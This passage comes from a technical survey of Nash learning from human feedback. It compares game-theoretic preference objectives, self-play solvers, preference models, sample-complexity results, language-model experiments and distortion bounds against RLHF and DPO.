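| Smith consistency | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t | t, log-odds |

The first condition only requires the payoff to separate wins from losses. The third requires a win to raise the payoff by exactly as much as the corresponding loss lowers it. A log-odds payoff satisfies all three conditions as long as no preference is unanimous, and gives a version of RLHF that still works when Bradley–Terry fails.

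With the square root, the solution can be a response that loses to all the others. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and D loses to each of them by 49.5% to 50.5%. An equal mixture of A, B and C has an average payoff of 0.700 against any one of them. D has a payoff of at least √0.495, or 0.704, against every response, so the solution always gives D. This happens because D never loses badly, and the square root penalises a bad loss more than it rewards an equally big win.

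The conditions also apply to errors in a learned preference model. Shi and colleagues show that the solution is still Condorcet consistent if the model always identifies the majority's choice and rates every response as equal to itself. Smith consistency also requires the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to one. Several models in use don't guarantee this, but averaging the predictions from the two orders would fix it.

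No smooth Ψ achieves preference matching, which requires π* to be the unique solution for every target π* that gives each response some probability. Under Bradley–Terry without ties there is always a Condorcet winner, so the solution under any Condorcet-consistent payoff puts all the probability on it. Shi and colleagues prove that payoffs without Condorcet consistency also fail, assuming that the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio x = π*(y)/π*(y'), that a response has a fixed payoff C against itself, and that neither the function nor C depends on the number of responses, n.

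If π* is the unique solution, its expected payoff must be the same against every response y'. Requiring this for every target forces the payoff to have the form a·log x + b + c/x. The part of the expected payoff that depends on y' is then

−a·log π*(y') + [C − b + c(n − 1)] · π*(y').

This can be constant for all targets only if a = 0 and the bracket is zero for every n, which requires c = 0 and b = C. The payoff is then the same for every pair, so every policy is a solution and π* is not unique.

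Matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on n, but for a language model n is enormous and usually unknown. The theorem also doesn't cover games with a penalty on the policy. The regularised game does match preferences under Bradley–Terry when the payoff is the log-odds, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, for the same reason that RLHF does.

### Is the objective too pessimistic?

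NLHF optimizes against the worst possible opponent, which a deployed model rarely faces. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) questions whether this pessimistic objective suits fine-tuning. In the 60/40 example, the Nash solution always gives A, which beats a uniformly drawn response 57% of the time, while B would beat one 63% of the time. If users mostly compare the model's answer with ordinary alternatives, B is arguably the better choice.

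The benefit of this pessimism is that the Nash solution doesn't depend on how often each alternative comes up, whereas B's advantage disappears if C is rare among them. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a developer knows which alternatives matter.

Koriyama and Liang replace the game with a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Given a current response y', the next response is y with probability proportional to

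π_ref(y) · exp(U(y', y)/β),

where U(y', y) is larger the more people prefer y to y'. Repeating this step leads to a stable distribution over responses, which becomes the trained policy's target. The distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and the factor is smaller when U is closer to a sum of separate scores for y and y'. If U is exactly such a sum, as it is for log-odds under Bradley–Terry, the first step already gives the RLHF solution.

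Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain and the regularised Nash game make nearly the same correction to RLHF when cycles are weak. With log-odds, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the chain gives A, B and C 29.4%, 36.1% and 34.5% of the time for the cycle with majorities of 55%, 60% and 65%. The Nash game gives 29.1%, 36.3% and 34.6%, and RLHF with the average log-odds as its reward gives 28.9%, 35.5% and 35.6%.

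With strong cycles and a weak penalty, the chain can lose Condorcet consistency. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and D beats each of them 51% of the time. At β = 0.1, the chain outputs D only 0.2% of the time, compared with 33% for the Nash game with the same payoffs. From A, the chain nearly always moves to C, which beats A by much more than D does, and then keeps going round the cycle.

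Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that NLHF maximises an average win rate, so a policy that occasionally does very badly scores the same as a steadier one with the same average. Their risk-sensitive games replace the average with a risk measure, such as the average over the worst outcomes. They prove that, with a KL penalty, the game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so developers need to train only one model. They also report better safety results with no significant loss in win rate.

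The main version treats risk as variation over the opponent's responses, not over annotators. Suppose that, in the earlier example where D loses narrowly to A, B and C, 49.5% of annotators rank D first and the rest rank it last. If players maximise the average over the worst half of outcomes with no KL penalty, one equilibrium gives D 95% of the time. D counts as safe because its win rate is always close to one half, although it is the most divisive response. A Condorcet winner would still always win, but the method is no longer Smith consistent. Horwitz and colleagues also describe versions with risk over groups of annotators, which are closer to the concern about harmed minorities.

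*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has the players move in turn, as in the leader–follower games named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader gives a response, and the follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Randomising no longer helps the leader, because the follower reacts to the actual response. Without a penalty, the leader can choose the response whose lowest win rate against any other response is highest, which voting theorists call the minimax rule. In the 55/60/65 cycle, the lowest win rates are 35% for A, 45% for B and 40% for C, so the leader always gives B and the follower replies with A.

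This removes the randomness of the Nash solution, which matters if an application needs consistent answers. It can also help a user who asks for another try. Suppose the three groups in a Condorcet cycle are equal in size and a user's favourite is A. Independent samples from the Nash policy include A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. If the first response is random and the follower then improves on each previous one, A appears within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. Sampling from the Nash policy without repeats would do equally well here. When users split 51 to 49 between two answers, the follower repeats the majority's answer, so further tries don't help the minority.

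Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play both leader and follower. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.0% for the leader's answers and 44.6% for the follower's revisions. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 61.9%. Each revision also requires the model to generate a second response.

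The table compares the methods without a KL penalty on the two examples in which A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities.

| Method | Probability of D when it loses to all three, 49.5% to 50.5% | Probability of D when it beats all three, 51% to 49% |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 0% | 100% |
| Markov chain, as β approaches 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Risk-sensitive game, worst half of outcomes | 95% | 100% |
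| Leader in the leader–follower game | 100% | 100% |
| IPO with uniform μ | 0% | 100% |

IPO matches NLHF on both examples without solving a game, though not on the 60/40 example.

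## How is the Nash solution computed, how much data does it need, and does it work?

To compute the Nash solution, a developer needs an estimate of P(y ≻ y') for any two responses and a way to find the Nash policy without listing every possible response.

### Models that compare two responses

NLHF estimates preferences with a model that takes both responses as input. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the better answer, then training it on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the model learns the true probability that one response is preferred to the other, regardless of how often each pair appears in the data. Developers can therefore keep the model and add new data as the policy changes, whereas they may have to refit a reward model.

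The preference model should be antisymmetric, which means that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one. A network that processes the two responses in sequence can break this rule by favouring whichever comes first. Processing responses in pairs also takes more compute. Comparing 100 responses with one another takes 4,950 passes through the network, even if each pair is processed in only one order, while a reward model needs 100.

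Compact models avoid both problems. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe the general preference model (GPM), which reads each response separately and represents it by a vector. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of preferring y to y' are

L · L' · sin(θ' − θ),

where L and L' are the lengths of the two vectors and θ and θ' are their angles. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the model is always antisymmetric. Three vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, and if each has a length of about 0.89, every majority is two thirds. Larger versions add up several terms of this kind.

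Two numbers per response can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. The fourth beats only responses whose vectors lie in the half-circle on one side of its own, and three vectors that form a cycle never fit in a half-circle. Four numbers are enough, since two can represent the cycle and the other two can make the fourth response beat all three. Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of numbers per response, there are some cycles that no other response can beat entirely. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and with four or more numbers, other vectors would give the same preferences within the cycle and allow a response that beats every member.

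Their own hybrid reward-cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary score to the GPM:

log-odds of y over y' = r(y) − r(y') + cyclic term.

This follows a theorem that any antisymmetric log-odds split uniquely into a difference of scores and a remainder that averages to zero for each response. The score is the same average log-odds that Wills and colleagues use. In the cycle with majorities of 55%, 60% and 65%, the scores of A, B and C are −0.14, 0.07 and 0.07. The cyclic term adds 0.41, a third of the sum of the three log-odds, to the winner's log-odds in each pair. The split is less exact in a trained model. In one of their trained models, the vectors did not average to zero as the theory requires, so the cyclic part also contained some of the ranking.

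Huang and colleagues tested the models on three-response cycles, which they built from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. They added a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the fourth response, which appears in half of the six pairs. It then rose towards 100% for the models that learned the cycle. A single score can get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. HRC learned to recognise the fourth response faster than a GPM with four numbers and ended up more accurate, while a GPM with two numbers never learned the cycle.

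The differences were much smaller on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses. With Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%, the best GPM 56.4% and the best HRC model 57.6%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%. Removing a constraint on vector length from one of the Llama HRC models raised its score by 0.6 points, so design details matter almost as much as the cyclic term. The benchmark also doesn't test cycles directly, so better accuracy on it may not come from representing them.

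### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, a policy trains against its own responses. In the simplest version, each round updates the policy to

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)),

where η is the step size. Responses that often beat the current policy become more likely.

Suppose a policy for rock–paper–scissors plays rock 50% of the time and the other two moves 25% each. Paper does best against this policy, so it becomes more common, which then favours scissors, and later rock again. With η = 4, the policy plays paper 73% of the time after three rounds, scissors 92% after six and rock 78% after eight. It never settles at the Nash solution, which plays each move one third of the time.

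Smaller steps slow the circling but don't stop it. The average of log π(y) over the three moves is highest at the solution, where each move has a probability of one third. The moves' win rates always average one half, so an update adds η/2 to this average and subtracts the logarithm of the normalising constant. Because a policy wins half the time against itself and the exponential function is convex, this logarithm is greater than η/2 unless the policy is already at the solution. The average therefore falls in every round before the policy reaches the solution, and the policy drifts outwards.

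The average of all the policies so far approaches the solution if the step size suits the number of rounds, because the policies favor each move in turn. But deploying this average would require storing every past model and picking one at random for each prompt. Researchers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the solution. A KL penalty helps by pulling the policy back towards π_ref in each round.

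### Nash-MD, SPPO and INPO

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a method that improves a policy while penalising its distance from a chosen starting point. Each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Set the new policy to π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

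Ordinary mirror descent starts from the same mixture but uses the current policy as the opponent. With shrinking steps, Nash-MD's last policy has a KL divergence from the penalised solution π* of

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1))

after T rounds. For β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds, although convergence may be faster in practice.

A language model can't compute these steps for every response, so the practical version samples one response from the current policy and another from an approximation of the mixture. It then applies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using the preference probability minus one half as the reward. Developers can set the weight of π_ref in the mixture anywhere from 0, which is self-play, to 1, which makes π_ref the only opponent.

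Two methods, SPO and SPPO, both short for self-play preference optimisation, drop the reference policy from the game. They sample several responses to a prompt and estimate each one's win rate against the others. SPO, from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses these win rates as rewards. SPPO, as Huang and colleagues describe it, trains the policy to minimise

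[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. For example, with η = 1, a response that wins 75% of the time should become about 1.28 times as likely. The guarantees for both methods apply to the average policy.

Estimating win rates takes many comparisons per prompt. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, needs only winners and losers, as DPO does. Define

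h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − (1 − ηβ) · log(π_t(y)/π_t(y')) − ηβ · log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')).

After an exact mirror-descent step, h equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. Because both responses come from π_t, INPO can replace this difference with the result of a single comparison, by the same argument as IPO. The loss is

(h(w, l) − η/2)²,

where w is the winner and l the loser. In the first round π_t is π_ref, so this is IPO's loss with 1/η in place of β. In each later round, the policy generates new pairs, so its opponent keeps up with it. Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence at a rate of 1/T, but they assume that no response's probability moves too far from its reference value.

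### Faster solvers and their assumptions

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a trial step to each round. The method first takes a trial step against the current policy, then goes back to the current policy and takes the real step against the trial policy. In rock–paper–scissors, a policy that plays too much rock takes a trial step towards paper. Rock does worse against this trial policy, so the real step reduces rock and moves the policy closer to the equilibrium.

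*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an older, related method called optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). OMWU's trial step reuses the previous round's opponent, so each round needs only one new set of win rates.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For the game with a KL penalty, the error is the KL divergence from the solution. For the game without one, it is the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent.

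| Method | KL penalty in the game | Policy that approaches the solution | Error after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | No | Average | 1/√T |
| Nash-MD and INPO | Yes | Last | 1/(β²T) |
| EGPO | Yes | Last | (1 − ηβ)^T |
| EGPO with a very small β | No | Last | 1/T |
| OMWU | No | Last | Falls exponentially after an initial phase |

The exponential rates are asymptotically much faster than 1/T, but they depend on strong assumptions. EGPO's theorem requires the step size η to be at most about 1/(2N), where N is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.1, the bound halves only every 14,000 rounds, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses. Noise in the win rates also leaves an error that further rounds don't remove.

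OMWU's guarantee requires a Nash solution that gives every response some probability. This requirement fails if there is a Condorcet winner. It also fails if some responses lose to every sensible answer, and a language model can produce endless nonsense of that kind. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under a class of algorithms that includes OMWU, even with two actions.

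Most of these proofs also assume that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network. It shows that self-play with pairs of sampled responses gives the same updates as online IPO, which applies IPO to fresh responses from the current policy. It also proves last-iterate convergence when β is large enough, and its experiments on small games suggest that training can become unstable when β is too small.

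They fix this by penalising the policy's distance from a recent copy of itself as well as from π_ref. This makes the game at each stage easier to solve, and the divergence from the solution shrinks by a constant factor per stage until it reaches a limit set by the error within stages. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated average of the model's parameters as the recent copy.

Koriyama and Liang prove that mirror descent converges faster when the preferences are closer to a sum of separate scores. If the preferences are close enough to such a sum, the policy can switch fully to its best response in each round without cycling.

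### Why the data must cover the challengers

Suppose annotators have compared A with B and B with C many times, but never A with C. A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A would beat C 69% of the time. Without that assumption, A might beat C 60% of the time and be the Condorcet winner, or beat C only 40% of the time, completing a cycle.

The two cases produce the same data but have different solutions. Always giving A is right in the first case but loses to C in the second. The safest compromise gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, and in each case some opponent beats it 53.3% of the time. More comparisons of the same pairs would not help, even though A, the best response in the first case, already appears in half of the data.

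In a game, the data must cover comparisons between the Nash policy's responses and every response that might challenge them. This condition is called unilateral concentrability, because only one player departs from the Nash policy. Its constant, C_uni, bounds how much larger the model's error can be on these comparisons than on the data. If π_ref gives the best response a third of the time and a challenger once in a thousand, only about one comparison in 1,500 is between the two. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that earlier work showed learning from a fixed dataset is impossible in the worst case without such coverage.

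### How many comparisons does it take?

Zhang, Chen and Jiang analyse a simple procedure, which fits a preference model by least squares and then computes the Nash solution of the fitted game with its KL penalty. With n comparisons and M candidate preference models, one of which is correct, the duality gap is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(M)/n.

The best earlier result for a fixed dataset, attributed to Ye and colleagues (2024), had a rate of 1/√n and relied on pessimism, or assuming low win rates for pairs with little data. The new proof gets a faster rate by using the shape of the penalised game. Near the solution, a small error in the policy worsens its performance by only about the square of that error. Errors in the fitted preferences shrink like 1/√n, so their squares shrink like 1/n. The data don't need to cover pairs that don't involve the Nash policy, because antisymmetry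 makes the errors on those pairs cancel.

The faster rate does not always give a smaller error bound. With β = 0.1, the factor in front is 1,010. If the older bound is about √(C_uni/n), then ignoring constants and logarithms, the new one is smaller only when n exceeds about a million times C_uni. The new bound also applies to the penalised game rather than the original one. To bring EGPO's gap in the original game below 0.05 with 100 responses, Zhou and colleagues set β to about 0.003, which makes 1/β³ around 50 million.

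Learning a single reward has a similar rate. Earlier work gives upper and lower bounds of order 1/n for choosing from a fixed list, with noisy rewards in the dataset and a KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) determines how much data is needed, up to logarithmic factors, in each of two regimes. Learning without a scalar reward therefore does not have to slow the improvement with n, but it needs more data to cover more pairs and choose among more complicated models. We can't conclude that games are easier than the RLHF problems with 1/√n bounds described earlier, because those bounds count reward lost to the KL penalty as an error.

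Training also adds optimisation error. Zhang, Chen and Jiang show that T rounds of self-play on the fitted game increase the gap by about 1/(β√T). For online training with shared parameters, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons with one prompt and 1/ε⁴ with many, under further conditions on the network.

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't guarantee good coverage, because a policy only tries responses it already gives. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/β. With β = 0.01, their bound implies a 90% chance that the gap stays large throughout the first 1.8 billion comparisons.

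This bound describes a worst case. In their own experiments, INPO worked well with β = 0.0025, a value at which the bound would rule out progress in any feasible amount of training. Useful responses were evidently much easier to find in these experiments than in the constructed game.

Their algorithm, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), also trains a second policy, the explorer, to find responses where estimates from the data are most uncertain. Another term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the last. The total error over T rounds then grows like √T, without the exponential factor. But the number of comparisons in round t grows like t³, so reaching an average gap of ε takes roughly 1/ε⁸ comparisons, far too many for practical use.

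A variant that solves each fitted game exactly has a total error of order d · log(T)/β, where d measures the complexity of the preference models. According to Nan and colleagues, earlier methods had a total error of order √T, kept the exponential factor, or required a linear preference model.

### Experiments with language models

The table shows the main comparisons with RLHF or a form of DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and the others are direct win rates. A language model made every final judgment.

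| Source | Nash-type method | Comparison | Feedback during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD | RLHF | Preference model for Nash-MD, reward model for RLHF | Nash-MD won 59.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | INPO | Iterative DPO | Preference model | 42.6% against 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | INPO | Iterative DPO | Reward model | 37.6% against 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2 |
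| Tiapkin and colleagues | Nash Prox | Online DPO | Preference model | Nash Prox won 53.4% |
| Nan and colleagues | INPO | XPO, an exploratory form of online DPO | Reward model | 45.8% against 40.8% on AlpacaEval 2 |

In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the models summarised Reddit posts and PaLM 2 judged the summaries. The choice of training opponent made a large difference. A policy trained against a mixture with a weight of 0.125 on π_ref beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for training against π_ref alone. They warn that this is not a fair comparison of RLHF and NLHF, because the two methods used different learned models and neither was carefully tuned.

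Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds with both INPO and iterative DPO, a form of online DPO. INPO led by 14.1 points when a preference model chose the winners and by 9.3 points when a Bradley–Terry reward model did. Representing cyclic preferences can't explain the 9.3-point lead, because a Bradley–Terry model can't represent them. The likely causes are INPO's squared loss and its penalty that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

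Switching from the reward model to the preference model raised INPO's win rate by 5.0 points and iterative DPO's by only 0.2. This is consistent with INPO making better use of preferences without a score. But the reward and preference models also judged ordinary, non-cyclic pairs differently, which could also explain the result.

Tiapkin and colleagues' test compares the objectives more directly, because every method trained on its own fresh responses, judged by the same 2-billion-parameter preference model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, then had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compare the results. Nash Prox, online DPO and online IPO each beat the starting model at least 93% of the time, but the differences between them were much smaller. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, although of these two only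 online IPO aims at a Nash solution. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore did not depend on aiming at a Nash solution.

Nan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with feedback from a reward model, so their results don't test cyclic preferences either. They compared INPO with DENPO, a practical version of their exploratory algorithm, at four step sizes. INPO scored 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2 at its default setting but fell to 26.8% with the largest steps, below the original model's 28.6%. DENPO scored slightly lower than INPO at the default setting, at 44.3%, but rose to 47.9% with the largest steps. Its main advantage in this test was stability with large steps.

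Implementation can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on safety prompts and used the same preference model for training and evaluation. Their own version of Nash-MD, which uses an IPO-style loss, beat the reference policy about 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the reinforcement-learning version in a public library. EGPO reached 77%, but it requires uniform sampling over responses, which the researchers had to approximate by making the model's output more random. Tiapkin and colleagues left both Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model tests because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours.

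Zhou and colleagues also report that their judge was non-transitive. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) beat Nash-MD about 53% of the time but had a slightly lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference policy. This is a small violation of strong stochastic transitivity. The preferences don't form a cycle, because MPO beat both Nash-MD and the reference policy, and Nash-MD beat the reference policy.

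Huang and colleagues come closest to testing whether modelling cycles improves a trained policy. They kept SPPO as the algorithm and changed the preference model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the win rate was 40.9% with Bradley–Terry, 42.1% with a GPM, and 46.8% with HRC and a new training schedule. At the setting they used, the schedule raises the cyclic part's weight from zero in round one to 0.42 in round three and lowers the score's weight from 2 to 1.58, so the best result came from a method that relied mostly on the score. HRC was also more accurate than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, so better judgments of ordinary pairs may explain some of the gain.

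Dropping the score helps most clearly in an artificial game. Tiapkin and colleagues generated preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can fit and trained small networks on them. Online DPO diverged, while Nash Prox came closest to the Nash solution. The language-model results above don't separate prompts with cyclic preferences from the rest, so they don't show whether the same advantage exists for real responses.

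Developers can already try this kind of training with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that includes a version of Nash-MD. Some of the research also comes from companies that build language models. Google DeepMind developed Nash-MD, and Tencent contributed to INPO. This shows industry interest, but not that either company has used the methods in a released model.

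## Which method serves the average user best?

A win rate measures how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, but not how much the answers help them. Average utility across users measures that more directly. Anonymous comparisons do not reveal it, so no method is guaranteed to choose the response with the highest average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee on how far it falls short of that average, while RLHF and DPO can do much worse.

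### The model

Each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, and these utilities can vary between users in any way. A user with utilities u prefers y to y' with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y'))), where the choice sharpness b is the same for everyone. Each comparison comes from a new user and involves two responses drawn independently from a distribution μ. The number of comparisons is unlimited.

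A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average. Under a KL limit, the method's policy and the best policy must both stay within the same KL divergence of π_ref. DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy in this setting, so they have the same distortion.

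Distortion is a measure from voting theory. If voters always pick the option they like more, their choices don't show how much more they like it, and choosing the option with the highest Borda score then has infinite distortion. Noisy choices give more information about the strength of a preference, because a user who barely prefers one response will often pick the other.

The table gives the distortion without a KL limit.

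| b | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Lowest possible, attained by NLHF | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

NLHF's distortion, given in the third column, is (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)), which is close to b/2 when b is large. For RLHF and DPO, only a range is known, with a lower end that grows like b and an upper end that grows like b²/4. IPO has the same range, since without a KL limit all three methods choose the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues suggest that b might be about 4.6, in which case users pick the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons. At that value, NLHF's distortion is 2.34.

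### Why every method loses something

Suppose b = 5 and there are 100 responses. One response has a utility of 1 for 2.47% of users and 0 for everyone else. The other 99 each have a utility of 0 for that 2.47% and 0.01 for everyone else. The first response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

The small group chooses the special response over any other 99.3% of the time, and the large group does so 48.8% of the time. Across all users, it is chosen exactly 50% of the time. All the other pairs are ties too, so the data can't show which response is special. A method that guesses will find it one time in 100, and the best response has about 2.5 times the average utility of such a guess. With more responses and a utility even smaller than 0.01, the ratio approaches 2.53.

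The loss arises because σ flattens out. A member of the small group gains 100 times as much from a favoured response as a member of the large group, but their choice probability is only about 39 times as far from one half. The ratio 100/39 is roughly the same 2.5.

### Why NLHF attains the bound

The proof bounds σ between two straight lines. The upper line is the tangent to the curve at d = 0, and the lower line joins the curve's points at d = 0 and d = 1. At b = 5, a user who gains d from a response chooses it with a probability that exceeds one half by at least 0.493d and at most 1.25d.

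A user who prefers y therefore chooses it over y' with a probability of at most 1/2 + 1.25(u(y) − u(y')). For a user who prefers y', the limit is 1/2 + 0.493(u(y) − u(y')). Utilities are never negative, so both limits are at most 1/2 + 1.25u(y) − 0.493u(y'). Averaging over users gives

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · U(y) − 0.493 · U(y'),

where U is average utility. The same inequality holds for policies.

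The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every other policy within the KL limit, including the best policy, which has the highest average utility. If y is the NLHF policy and y' is the best policy, the left-hand side is therefore at least zero. This means the best policy's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times that of the NLHF policy.

The argument does not depend on μ, π_ref or the size of the KL limit, so NLHF has the same guarantee with or without a KL limit. The argument also holds for other limits, such as one on the χ² divergence, as long as the allowed policies form a closed convex set.

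Developers usually apply a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. The guarantee then compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from π_ref than it is. This makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Gölz and colleagues point out that a method that never changed π_ref would satisfy it perfectly, because π_ref would be compared only with itself.

### How RLHF can choose badly

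Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. That response wins at least half the time against a random response from μ, but it may do poorly against the best response. The upper bound for RLHF therefore uses the inequality twice, first to compare the chosen response with the average response in the data, and then to compare it with the best one. Each step can lose a factor of 2.53, for a combined factor of 6.42.

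The following example, with b = 5, uses round numbers in Gölz and colleagues' construction for the lower bound.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 2.5% of users | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 2% of users | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Utility for 95.5% of users | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Average utility | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Share of sampled responses | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Borda score | 0.5005 | 0.5000 | 0.5008 |

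NLHF always gives A, because A beats B 50.03% of the time and C 50.80% of the time. RLHF always gives C, which has less than a third of A's average utility, because 96% of the opponents in the data are B and C beats B slightly more often than A does, 50.10% of the time. If the three responses had equal shares of the sample, A would have the highest Borda score and RLHF would give A too.

The example depends on very small margins. Distinguishing C's 50.10% win rate against B from a tie at 95% confidence would require about 880,000 comparisons of those two responses. With less data, any of the three could rank first.

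Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of score to votes on whole models, so Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which makes the ranking depend more on which models are compared with each other.

### Larger losses under a KL limit

A KL limit can make RLHF's choice much worse, because it may rule out the responses that the scores describe well. Suppose again that b = 5. For 97% of users, C has a utility of 1, A has 0.2 and B has 0. For the other 3%, B has a utility of 1, and A and C have 0. The averages are 0.97 for C, 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B. C makes up 99% of the sampled responses, and A and B make up 0.5% each. But π_ref never gives C and gives A and B half the time each, and the KL limit allows any mixture of those two.

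People prefer A to B 71% of the time, so NLHF always gives A, which has about 6.5 times B's average utility. RLHF always gives B because nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, which B wins slightly more often than A (3.6% of the time versus 3.2%). Most users think both are far worse than C and hardly ever choose either, but the few who love B reliably choose it, which gives B the higher score.

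The ratio grows quickly with b. At b = 10, suppose the majority gives A a utility of 0.1 and B's supporters are only 0.02% of users. If C makes up slightly more than 99.99% of the sample, RLHF still favors B, and the ratio is about 500, while NLHF's bound is 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow at least exponentially in b, as e^(Ω(b)).

The average user can fare even worse if the developer doesn't draw the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses for three equally common types of user, in which each response beats the one before but has a lower average utility. The first gives everyone a utility of 0.333. The second gives one type nothing and the other two 0.488 each, so the average falls to 0.325, but at b = 5 it beats the first 50.9% of the time. The third beats the second 52.3% of the time with an average of 0.305, and the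 fourth beats the third 55.0% of the time with an average of 0.265.

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise along the chain and RLHF chooses the last response. Making the chain longer can bring that response's average utility as close to zero as we like, so RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any value of b. NLHF also uses the rare comparisons between distant responses, such as the first and fourth in this chain, where the first wins 56% of the time. With unlimited data, NLHF keeps its guarantee as long as every pair has some chance of being compared.

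### When the comparisons match the reference policy

These constructions leave open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from π_ref. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this for RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before training the policy. Their 2026 paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is a reply that shares an author with the original paper. They show that a mismatch between μ and π_ref causes the exponential loss. In what they call a representative range of KL strengths, the distortion is of order b · R, up to logarithmic factors, where R is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under μ and π_ref. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order b, which matches NLHF up to a constant factor.

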